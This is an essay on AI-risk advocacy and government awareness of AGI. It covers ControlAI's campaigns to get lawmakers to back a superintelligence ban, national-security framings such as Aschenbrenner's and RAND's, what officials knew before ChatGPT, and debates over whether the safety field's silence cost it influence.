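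The worry about readiness proved partly right, since being unprepared lost him some influence, though it did no visible harm. Many staff asked whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. He thought they would have taken him more seriously if he had brought some, along with a one-page summary and business cards. According to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, met more than 50 congressional staff and began drafting a model bill. Their group later failed to find enough funding.

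Wasil's account supports the race worry more than he seems to have noticed. He usually listed loss of control and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among other dangers and rarely stressed them, which he later regretted. In a review written after he had spent longer in Washington, he said that it usually responds to a dangerous new technology by making sure America leads in it, so that no adversary can spring a surprise. He thought this doesn't work for AI mainly because the AI itself may pursue the wrong goals. A staff member who heard about "global security risks" but missed that point had been given a reason to speed up. Nobody knows whether any of them drew that conclusion, but Wasil also felt strong pressure from others in the field not to be too direct, which would have made the misunderstanding more likely.

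### ControlAI's plan

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, was much blunter. Its strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has two steps. Campaigners first design policies, such as a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and licences for advanced AI. They then inform everybody who matters in a democracy, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and ask each to take a public position.

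The campaign began with British lawmakers in late 2024. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* by lgonza and a co-author. About three full-time advisers collected them, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Just under half of the lawmakers they met who were not already supporters went on to sign. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

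The totals have kept rising. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the latest figure, more than 400 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, with more than 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters. One staff member ran the Canadian campaign, which ControlAI says reached more than 120 MPs and senators in about nine months. The American number needs more care because it includes staff. ControlAI counts over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, but by lgonza's count in May only 18 of the people it had met were members.

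The statement that British lawmakers sign is milder than the campaign's own message. It mentions extinction only by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called preventing it a global priority. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation. The Labour government had made that promise, so Labour MPs who signed were asking their own party to keep it.

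ControlAI's staff were later able to argue directly for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem, according to its report *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The milder statement had 93 signatories at Westminster, so ControlAI kept a good deal of its support when it asked for much more.

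The government refused to back the bill. Sobel had introduced it as a backbencher, and bills of that kind very rarely become law.

### What the signatures prove

In February 2026, when ControlAI had 112 British signatures, a sceptical reader on LessWrong counted 35 MPs among them, out of 650 in the Commons, and searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres' effect on the climate. The same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so it was apparently not hard to gather a few dozen signatures against some aspect of AI.

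The plan's originator replied that the campaign was meant to refute people who thought politicians couldn't be talked to about extinction at all. The signatures do refute that. But the reader had asked whether a lawmaker who signed would use any political capital on the subject, and the signatures give little evidence either way.

lgonza tried to measure success by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and placed it among the fastest and cheapest. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, whose staff commented on the draft, and they disclosed this. Their result depends on whom they count. If peers and members of the devolved legislatures are left out, ControlAI won about 46 MPs in sixteen months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won 192 in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership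 of the European Union, signed up 87 in about twelve months.

But both of those campaigns were about subjects every MP had already heard of, and the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and well-connected leaders. ControlAI matched the pace of an established climate campaign on a subject that most MPs were hearing about for the first time. That is impressive, but recruiting MPs is still far from passing a law. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for binding climate targets before Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008.

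Backbenchers can embarrass a government, but ministers write most of its laws, and ministers met far more often with the AI industry and its allies than with ControlAI. lgonza found records of 530 meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for technology held nearly nine meetings with industry for each one with anybody else.

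### Who still keeps quiet

In February 2026, the originator of ControlAI's plan accused most policy groups and think tanks of still avoiding the subject. Before the campaign started, "many" experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and advised working on current problems instead. In the originator's view, the AI safety community had spent a decade finding clever alternatives to telling people about the danger, and the people who proposed them thought they were being professional.

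A critic pointed out that the experts were unnamed, so nobody could check their advice. If they had recommended better testing of AI systems and more money for Britain's AI Security Institute, they might still turn out to be right. ControlAI's own record also complicates the accusation. To raise money, it had first run short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes. Another critic suspected that the deepfakes campaign was really meant to slow AI down. ControlAI's side denied that the campaign was misleading and said that non-consensual pornography and fraud were serious harms in themselves.

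In mid-2026 the head of a French think tank made a similar complaint with more evidence, in an essay arguing that the field now lacked political will rather than research. The writer had a list of good ideas that nobody had put into practice, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and doubted that another fifty-page paper would change that. In the writer's experience, almost all the think tanks whose staff discussed extinction freely in private obscured it in public. About ten organisations, most of which had called for international limits on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific danger, not even cyberattacks, because they hoped it would gain them access. The writer's group hesitated for two weeks before declining to sign, but it had removed the page on risks from its own website to look more like an institution.

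Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised something like loss of control and under 1% discussed extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. These counts don't separate the organisations that are holding back from those that think the subject is nonsense, but the writer suspected a good deal of self-censorship.

According to the essay, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. That rate is too fast for those counts, since even growth from one member to 40 over that period would mean doubling every seven or eight months, and growth from five would mean doubling about once a year. The writer counted only about three members who had gone beyond talk to serious action.

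The essay's most useful point is that one conversation does little. In the best experiments on persuading voters, a ten-minute talk on the doorstep shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly a move from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". A minister's adviser with twenty other priorities will probably move less. The writer concluded that policymakers need to hear the same message several times from independent people, and complained that funders treated this as duplication. If that is right, counts of lawmakers briefed once, like ControlAI's, overstate how much anyone's mind has changed, and the old fear that one careless conversation could start an arms race looks exaggerated.

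The writer ran a group that did this work and admitted the conflict of interest. The essay also addressed the objection that raising awareness without a concrete request leads people to race or to found new AI companies, as had happened with OpenAI. The writer partly agreed, and thought people raising awareness should bring concrete requests, which the field now had.

### The national-security turn

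ControlAI asked lawmakers to stop superintelligence. Others told officials that America had to build it first, or at least plan for someone building it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He had worked for FTX's charitable fund, so he came from the same circles as the researchers who had kept quiet. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI systems doing AI research could then quickly produce superintelligence, which would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He also thought the companies guarded their work so badly that China could steal it. He expected the American government to take charge of the project by about 2027 or 2028, and wanted the United States to have a big enough lead to slow down for safety at the dangerous moment. He called this outlook "AGI realism". Its tenets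 are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that America must not botch it.

*Situational Awareness* contained the message that people worried about a race had tried for a decade to keep from officials. An insider wrote it and filled in nearly every detail. It also warned about safety, but the warning depended on winning first. In terms of RAND's two-country model, the essay would raise the value a government places on coming first far more than it would change how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be.

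Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related argument in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. He hoped controls on chips might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI, and that a temporary lead might become lasting.

A student of international relations replied to both men on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student wrote that scholars have argued for decades about whether a world with one dominant power is safer, and that the AI realists had treated the answer as obvious. The student also argued that technology decides fewer wars than they assumed, because most wars are limited. The United States lost in Afghanistan to a far weaker enemy because it was never willing to commit the resources total victory would have required. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would make victory easy, but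 the student had considered this and thought nobody could justify much confidence in it.

The student's better argument was that a short lead would make war more likely in the period that was supposed to be safe. If rivals could catch up within a few years, a country that wanted to control how everyone built AI would have to use its advantage, perhaps by force, before it disappeared. The student also argued that governments could treat only particular activities as security matters, such as releasing dangerous models for anyone to download or connecting them to weapons, and leave ordinary economic competition alone. As a precedent, the student cited the distinction between strategic and tactical nuclear weapons, which had supposedly allowed tight rules on the tactical ones. Arms treaties mostly limited strategic weapons instead, but they still show that states can regulate one part of a technology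 and keep another. The student admitted not knowing what should replace AGI realism and thought it might already be too late to displace it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) started from the same premise as Aschenbrenner but reached a different recommendation. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale. They argued that no great power would let a rival build a machine that could dominate it, and that it would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They advised Washington to prepare for it, keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and stay economically competitive. They opposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI because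 they thought it would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They made the case against racing in terms familiar to defence officials, but their strategy required both sides to rely on untested threats.

RAND's change was the most striking, given how little its president, Jason Matheny, had reportedly told a senator about apocalyptic risks in 2023. It set up a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, and in February 2025 two of its researchers published a list of five problems that AGI could cause for national security:

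- a sudden decisive weapon
- a broad shift in power between countries
- weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts
- AI systems that act on their own and escape control
- instability while everyone waits to see which of these happens

They presented the list as a way to test any proposed strategy and did not predict when AGI would arrive, so officials could use the list without believing in AGI.

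On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, held a meeting about AGI in the US Capitol. The Future of Life Institute was its partner and paid for the meeting. About 80 people came, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records that attendees could not agree on what AGI was. One speaker described it as "millions of programmers", limited only by computing power, and another as a "deception machine" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war.

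The panellists broadly agreed on the need for "no-regrets" steps, meaning measures worth taking whether or not AGI arrived soon. These included independent government testing, war games about losing control of an AI, channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordinating centre modelled on the one for counterterrorism. The panellists were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. They also warned against describing competition with China as a simple race to AGI, since China was putting more effort into spreading AI through its existing industries. The Federation of American Scientists thus told officials much of what researchers following the discretion norm had left out, but in a form that people worried about a race could have accepted.

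Some former officials also raised the subject in China. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Steven Kelly and Mark Beall described quiet preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing to see whether the United States and China could work together to avoid losing control of AI. Kelly had served on the National Security Council staff, and Beall had directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre before leading the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The formal models favour warnings that reach both governments.

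### Laws and changed minds

Meetings and papers are easy to count, and the groups responsible for them have good reason to publish the numbers. Laws are also easy to count, but it is hard to tell who caused them.

| Effort | What its organisers did | What followed | Why the cause is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil, 2023 | 50–70 meetings with congressional staff | A few lasting contacts | ChatGPT had already made staff curious |
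| ControlAI in Britain | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | Two debates in the Lords, an amendment, and a bill the government opposes | Some signatories may have been worried already |
| ControlAI in Canada | More than 120 lawmakers briefed | More than 30 supporters and a series of hearings | AI was in the news throughout |
| Federation of American Scientists | A meeting of about 80 people | A list of policy options | Lieu had signed a statement on extinction years earlier |

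The British amendment followed closely from a briefing, and ControlAI clearly helped to bring it about. In March 2026 Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, tabled it to a government cybersecurity bill with the group's help. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Parliament had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote in May, so it had not changed the law.

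The link between briefings and government action is looser in Washington. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders had hosted a briefing with experts for colleagues the week before, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had so far done little to restrain the industry. Congress did order the Pentagon's committee on AGI, but it is hard to say whose advice, if anyone's, led to it.

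What officials discuss has changed more than the law. By July 2026 a registered lobbyist could list "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" under defence on an ordinary federal disclosure form. That year a House subcommittee brought together lawmakers, AI executives and academics to discuss AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes how the discussion quickly turned to whether AI might dwarf every other challenge facing the country.

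Advocates of briefing can't take credit for all of this. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* ties Congress's attention to attacks carried out by AI systems, and reports that on 9 September 2026 OpenAI emailed some congressional offices, urging them to pass AI safety legislation. An office that became interested that autumn might have been responding to the news, OpenAI's email, a constituent's letter or a briefing a year earlier.

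Events don't always persuade officials either. The French think-tank head found that those who heard about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, worried only about cyberattacks, and that some asked whether it was just hype.

lgonza compared whole campaigns, which can't separate the effect of a briefing from existing differences between lawmakers who agree to one and those who don't. ControlAI wrote to British lawmakers without prior contacts. If it had written to them in random order, anyone could now run a better test by comparing what the early and late recipients said about AI in Parliament.

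The evidence on whether open engagement encouraged a race is no better. American policy became more openly competitive after *Situational Awareness*, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The student who criticised AGI realism thought it was becoming the dominant view. But American officials had been trying to hold back China's chip industry since before Aschenbrenner wrote the essays, and DeepSeek had alarmed them. AI companies also had their own reasons to promote a race, and far more meetings in which to do it. Blaming the essays would require evidence that an official changed a budget or a programme after reading them, or a memo that borrowed their argument.

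If any of the briefings sped up AI development, Aschenbrenner's message is more likely to have been the cause than Wasil's or ControlAI's, because he told officials that America must lead, while they mostly asked officials to regulate. But the staff members Wasil briefed already wanted to know how to regulate without losing to China before anyone had given them *Situational Awareness*.

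## What governments already knew

The discretion norm could prevent a race only if officials would otherwise have overlooked AGI. By 2017, when Flynn described his "wide consensus", the idea was already public. Bostrom's book had been a bestseller for three years, and the White House had explained the intelligence explosion in an official report. Researchers could still avoid telling officials how seriously they themselves took the idea.

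Governments were competing over AI by 2017 at the latest, but mostly over technologies such as face recognition, factory robots and self-driving cars, which nobody in AI safety was hiding. An official plan to lead the world in AI is therefore weak evidence that the government behind it had noticed AGI.

### The White House and the Pentagon, 2016 and 2017

The best early evidence is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report. The report called AGI a "notional future AI system", described the intelligence explosion and how, in the worst case, humans could go extinct, and cited papers by MIRI and FHI.

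The Obama administration treated superintelligence as distant speculation. The president's science adviser and his chief technology officer wrote in the covering letter that broadly human-level AI was "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. The committee advised that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". President Obama, who discussed the book *Superintelligence* with WIRED that year, also thought superintelligence was not an immediate threat.

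The White House's 20-year forecast ran to 2036, and Open Philanthropy was then estimating at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by that year. The two forecasts were about slightly different things, but they were compatible, since something with a 10% chance is still unlikely. Open Philanthropy thought a chance of that size justified spending a great deal of money, while the White House thought the issue could wait.

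The committee's main argument for waiting was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, it should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and fund some research on later problems. This was reasonable for most of the policies the committee considered, but it left out any measure that makes sense only if AGI is coming, such as an agreement between states not to race for it.

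The subcommittee on AI that developed the report, which explained the intelligence explosion to the public, included representatives of the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council. These are the agencies that someone worried about an AI race would least want to alert.

The White House report compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that the officials knew this understated AI's impact and wanted to avoid alarming people. He was guessing, but published documents show only what officials were willing to print.

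In 2017 the Pentagon also received a report on AI and AGI research from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. JASON wrote that most computer scientists thought claims of existential threats from AI were "at best uninformed", and that AGI's visibility was out of proportion to its success. Defence officials could then find expert grounds in the report for dismissing warnings about AGI.

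### China's plan and a disputed phrase

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its AI plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the aims include a "first-mover advantage" and making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The goal is clearly leadership in AI in general, for use in factories, hospitals, courts and the armed forces.

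Two passages come closer to AGI. The State Council wanted research on combining human and machine intelligence until learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". One item in a list of basic theories contains the Chinese phrase for general AI, which the translators rendered as "common AI". The State Council also mentioned dangers, asking for international study of "robot alienation" and for AI that stays "secure and controllable".

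Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese phrase means AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the plan made generalisable intelligence a "core research target". But the article quotes the phrase from the plan and later says that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the phrase and "AGI" used interchangeably. But a CSET translator's note says Chinese writers usually use the phrase to mean broadly capable AI, rather than AI that resembles human cognition.

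A single item in a long list would not be a national goal on either reading. In mid-2025 the consultancy Sinolytics still thought that China had not officially adopted AGI as a national goal (*Chasing artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

A government's spending is better evidence of its interest in AGI than its vocabulary. In 2020, the computer vision expert Song-Chun Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with backing from the city government and the science ministry. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which sounds much more like AGI than like a versatile chatbot. In 2025, SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, counted it as one of at least two Chinese national programmes openly trying to achieve AGI.

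At least one state was funding research on something like AGI two years before ChatGPT. One institute is much smaller than a Manhattan Project, but it is the clearest exception to the claim that no government was acting on the idea. Zhu had returned to China after a career at the University of California, Los Angeles, and probably did not need a warning from Oxford to think of pursuing AGI.

### Two documents from 2021

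The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, wrote about AI as a contest. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, it wrote that "America must lead the charge" and that the winners of the AI competition would be well placed to win "a much larger game" for control of the world's digital platforms and the data that flows through them.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave general AI a short item in a list of research frontiers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of its final report, the commission wrote that AI so far had shown "narrow and deep competencies" fundamentally different from human abilities. It cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of how hard it is to forecast AI, remarking that few people five years earlier would have predicted machines that could write almost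 like humans.

The commissioners could easily have known more than they wrote in *Final Report* (2021), by Schmidt, Work and colleagues. They included CSET's Jason Matheny, formerly of FHI, who probably knew the case for AGI as well as anyone in Washington. He may have made it and failed to persuade the others, thought it too speculative, or kept it to himself. If the discretion norm did keep something important from the American government before ChatGPT, it would have happened in a body like this.

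British officials went furthest. Their *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" but that it was critical to "take seriously the possibility of AGI". It said that worry about AI whose goals conflict with people's was not limited to the fringes of the field, and linked to a 2016 article by Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Officials also promised to assess long-term risks across government.

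In the strategy, officials treated AGI as a possible danger but not an urgent one. They noted that since the 1950s the promised advances in AI had always been "about 20 years away", and they gave priority to the effects of existing systems. Most of the strategy concerned skills, investment and the spread of AI through the economy.

Apart from the disputed Chinese phrase, nobody in these documents said that their country had to be the first to develop AGI itself. People worried about a race had feared giving officials that belief.

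### Companies, celebrities and a candidate

Officials could also have learned about AGI from the companies. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, described its aim as solving intelligence. *Position* (2023), a paper on measuring progress towards AGI, quotes OpenAI's mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI had put AGI in its published charter by 2018, so any official who looked up the company could have found it.

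Elon Musk was co-chair of OpenAI when he publicly warned US governors about AI in 2017, which many researchers were reluctant to do even in private. The informal norm against raising AGI with governments restrained only the people who accepted it, and laboratories had reasons to talk to officials, such as wanting money, staff or favorable rules. A single founder with access to the White House could therefore make the researchers' silence pointless.

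Some politicians had listened. In her 2017 memoir about losing the presidential election, Hillary Clinton recalled that Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence. Every campaign trip to Silicon Valley had left her more alarmed. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall meeting in Iowa, and she wondered afterwards whether she should have. She largely believed the warning but said little about it to voters, apparently for the same reason that many researchers said little to politicians.

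Some of these signals depended on the people who were keeping quiet. Dafoe's article came from inside the field, as did the MIRI and FHI papers that the White House cited. A 2021 United Nations report that mentioned existential risk and "long-termism" borrowed vocabulary from Oxford philosophers. The list therefore overstates how much governments would have picked up if everyone in the field had stayed silent. It also shows that the field's public writing reached officials, whatever people said in meetings.

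### Gooen's question

In *Why don't governments seem to mind*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2021, Ozzie Gooen asked why governments weren't bothered that several companies were openly trying to build AGI. If a company announced that it could hack any computer on the planet, or that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, officials would surely react, he wrote, but companies that announced they were working on AGI got "crickets". He assumed that governments took the announcements for overconfident "marketing-speak".

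Many people who understood computers took them the same way. When somebody shared the question on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most commenters thought AGI was a pipe dream. One reader who worked in data science said they had never met anyone outside effective altruism who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. The same reader added that investors did not seem to believe it either, since DeepMind had been valued at only about $400 million in 2014.

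Haydn Belfield thought officials were about as interested in existing AI as in clean technology or satellites. He expected them to pay attention to transformative AI when it got closer, as they had with nuclear and biological weapons. Greg Colbourn replied that a 10% chance of aliens landing within 15 years would justify preparing at once. David Manheim thought if governments had reliable news that aliens were ten years away, they would respond "by fighting about it and commissioning studies".

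Jackson Wagner compared AGI with other grand corporate plans, such as settling Mars or replacing national currencies, which governments also seemed to ignore. Another reader replied that officials took the practical matters those businesses raised seriously, such as rocket launches and tax evasion, and sensibly ignored the rest. Most governments treated AI the same way, regulating or funding existing systems and ignoring what companies said about AGI.

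Manheim also warned against reading too much into public inaction. The Pentagon can't openly interfere with an American company, he wrote, and the FBI can only enforce existing laws. The agencies with the power to write rules were already working on current uses of AI. Gooen found it easy to imagine that a few people in intelligence were following AGI closely without anyone outside knowing, but had no evidence of it.

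Gooen's question is useful because officials can be informed without being convinced. An informed official has heard that companies are trying to build AGI and that some serious people think it could be decisive. A convinced official also thinks this is likely enough, and soon enough, to justify spending money or writing a law. White House staff were informed but unconvinced when they wrote the 2016 report.

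When another reader asked what it would look like if the US government did mind, Gooen gave a list that can be checked against the public record.

| What Gooen expected to see | The public record before ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Politicians talking about AGI | Clinton did, in a book written after the election |
| Intelligence staff asking questions at AGI events | No public evidence |
| Security officials dealing with worried researchers and AI companies | Matheny and Schmidt sat on the same commission |
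| Laws that single out AGI | Nothing like the Pentagon committee that Congress ordered in 2025 |
| Official reports that explore scenarios in detail | About a page in 2016, and JASON's dismissal in 2017 |
| Governments hiring people who work on AGI | China's backing for the Beijing institute |

### Would they have noticed anyway?

The decision rule depends heavily on q, the chance that a government would notice AGI's importance anyway. If noticing means hearing that AGI is important, q was close to 1 in the United States by 2016. If it means believing this strongly enough to act, the chance in any single year before ChatGPT was low. The White House explained the intelligence explosion in 2016, but American policy on AGI barely changed over the next six years.

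Whether governments believed in AGI matters more than what they knew about it, because only a convinced government would start a race. Defenders of the norm have a real argument here, since no major power appears to have been racing towards AGI and there was still a race to prevent. A researcher whom officials trusted might have convinced them.

But few people who expected AGI within a few decades had good reason to think governments would stay unconvinced until it arrived, because AI would have to improve visibly on the way and officials who already knew the argument would notice. Silence could therefore only delay governments' reaction, unless AGI came so soon that they didn't react before it existed, which was Campos's worry. Belfield's prediction that they would react as the technology got closer has held up better. Flynn's anonymous critic said in 2017 that officials would hear about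 AI whether or not cautious people told them. That was true of AI generally, but it took about five more years to become true of AGI.

Both the dangers and the benefits of a briefing were also probably smaller than people assumed. If Bostrom, Musk and Hawking had not moved the government to act, an unknown researcher with a half-hour appointment was unlikely to start an arms race or win any safeguards. In the decision rule, r and b were both low for most speakers, though perhaps not for someone in Matheny's position.

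Officials in these years were mostly following expert opinion. The White House committee wrote that it agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts, and JASON reported what most computer scientists thought. Researchers could argue with computer scientists without breaking the norm, and changing expert opinion would probably have done more to convince governments than lobbying them directly, as the effect of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in 2023 suggests.

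By late 2026, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, and a bill to ban superintelligence was before the British parliament. China's new five-year plan included a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", although *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the promise takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages.

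## The costs blamed on the silence

Many of the harshest critics of the discretion norm were in the field themselves, and they wrote in 2023, when ChatGPT had made their case easy to argue. They blamed the norm for wasting years, leaving the field without plans, misleading officials, breeding distrust, and letting others explain AGI to governments first. These charges reflect different worries, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

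### Lost years

Oliver Habryka had complained that people in AI governance were the loudest in urging others to say less about extinction. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, he guessed that without this pressure the public statements of 2023 could have come at least a year earlier. He also saw a decent chance that the field could have made extinction a respectable subject around 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were paying attention. He thought the field held back to keep the goodwill of AI companies, and of officials who would find such talk weird.

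The best reply is that people did speak up in those years and it didn't work. Musk warned the governors, and the White House explained the intelligence explosion in print. A commenter on Katja Grace's essay about slowing down AI thought the obstacle was scientific opinion, because officials won't act on a public fear that their advisers call confused. Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI, thought people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI. If so, hardly anyone in government would have acted before ChatGPT, no matter who warned them.

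Habryka could answer that a few famous men speaking out is not the same as a whole profession doing so. One LessWrong user, who had interviewed policy people while evaluating a grant, thought extinction would sound much less strange if 50 people from FHI, Open Philanthropy and the AI companies openly put the risk above 10%. Nobody tried that in 2015, but FHI was tiny then, and it is hard to know whether 50 such people existed.

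The same user explained the fear of "poisoning the well". In the feared scenario, young enthusiasts get meetings in Congress, propose licences for AI developers, and show that they don't know how Congress works. The staff are polite but laugh about it afterwards. When an established think tank brings almost the same proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with fools. Nearly everyone the user interviewed worried about this, and the user thought the effect was probably real. The risk is a good reason for amateurs to prepare, but it doesn't justify respected experts saying less. The user also suggested that people who lose credibility for a prediction might regain it when the prediction starts coming true.

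A one-year delay is more plausible than a seven-year one. The commenter from OpenAI thought people in Washington had been too cautious even after ChatGPT, and that delay is the hardest to excuse because officials were already asking about AI. The commenter added that outsiders tend to underrate the people in Washington, who can't talk about much of what they achieve. Most of this delay came from the worry about credibility, since Habryka's governance people feared looking like clowns.

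### No plans on the shelf

In the summer of 2023 Ras1513, a LessWrong reader for at least ten years, asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* Ras1513 wanted to know why nobody had written "battle plans" years earlier, with media training, simple explanations for every level of education, answers to common objections and contacts in politics. Ras1513 thought twenty years was long enough to train a generation of people and place them in key policy jobs, following the model of the Federalist Society, which did something similar with conservative lawyers in the United States.

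Several readers answered that some of this work existed. Rob Miles had been making YouTube videos about AI safety since 2017. Rohin Shah had been writing a newsletter on the research since 2018, and Kelsey Piper began writing for Vox that year. Dan Hendrycks had started a textbook because he thought people could become experts on the risk only by living in Berkeley. Ras1513 was encouraged but had not known about much of this work. One reader rejected the premise, arguing that extinction had become a semi-respectable worry within months because of 20 years of groundwork.

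The most informative answer came from someone who had worked at FHI and who, around 2019, expected a public quarrel between people who studied AI's existing harms and people who worried about catastrophe. This person suggested that each group could help prevent it by attending the other's conferences and writing papers in the other's language, but nobody had time. FHI had dozens of subjects like this, each big enough for a whole organisation, and each got about a fifth of one junior person's attention. A project on how to talk to the public about catastrophic risk made no progress for the same reason.

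Others blamed the silence on a wrong forecast. In the early 2000s many people in the field thought AGI would depend more on insight than on money, so they pictured a brilliant programmer building it in a basement. Lobbying governments would be of little use in that case. By the time it was clear that a few large companies would build AGI first, researchers had long been in the habit of ignoring politics.

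A shortage of people and a bad forecast explain much of the unpreparedness without any norm of discretion. But that norm, or something close to it, can be seen in how the field treated people who tried to reach the public. In 2022 Hendrycks's group ran a competition for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk. Many LessWrong readers objected that it was too political, and one person in the discussion thought their hostility had put people off advocacy. The organisers also found nearly all the entries poor, so the competition may have taught them how much work good arguments need. The organiser of a volunteer team that explains AI safety to the public said the field's thinkers had little faith in public debate and had sometimes actively discouraged broad outreach.

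The race and credibility worries don't excuse the failure to prepare proposals, because researchers could have drafted a bill privately without alerting any government or embarrassing anyone. Preparation need not have cost much either. One reader thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million, several years earlier, on five to ten accessible books about AI and biological risks. CSET's founding grant was $55 million. The readiness worry is most to blame, because people treated the lack of proposals as a reason to wait. In 2023 Akash Wasil still had no draft legislation to give the congressional staff who asked for it.

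### Misled listeners

In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe, two leaders of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They said that too many people in AI safety thought stopping progress towards AGI would be best but wasn't feasible, and so argued for something feasible and kept quiet about their preference for stopping in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because in their view hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie whatever the motive.

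Leahy and Gabe also said the silence made it harder to win support for a halt. When they asked for that support, politicians and investors often replied that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Leahy and Gabe believed that much of the community privately agreed with them. Their main example was the response to "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to add safeguards, or pause, as its models become more dangerous. Safety researchers had praised these policies much more loudly than they had said that progress should stop, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei could then describe a moratorium as an extreme position.

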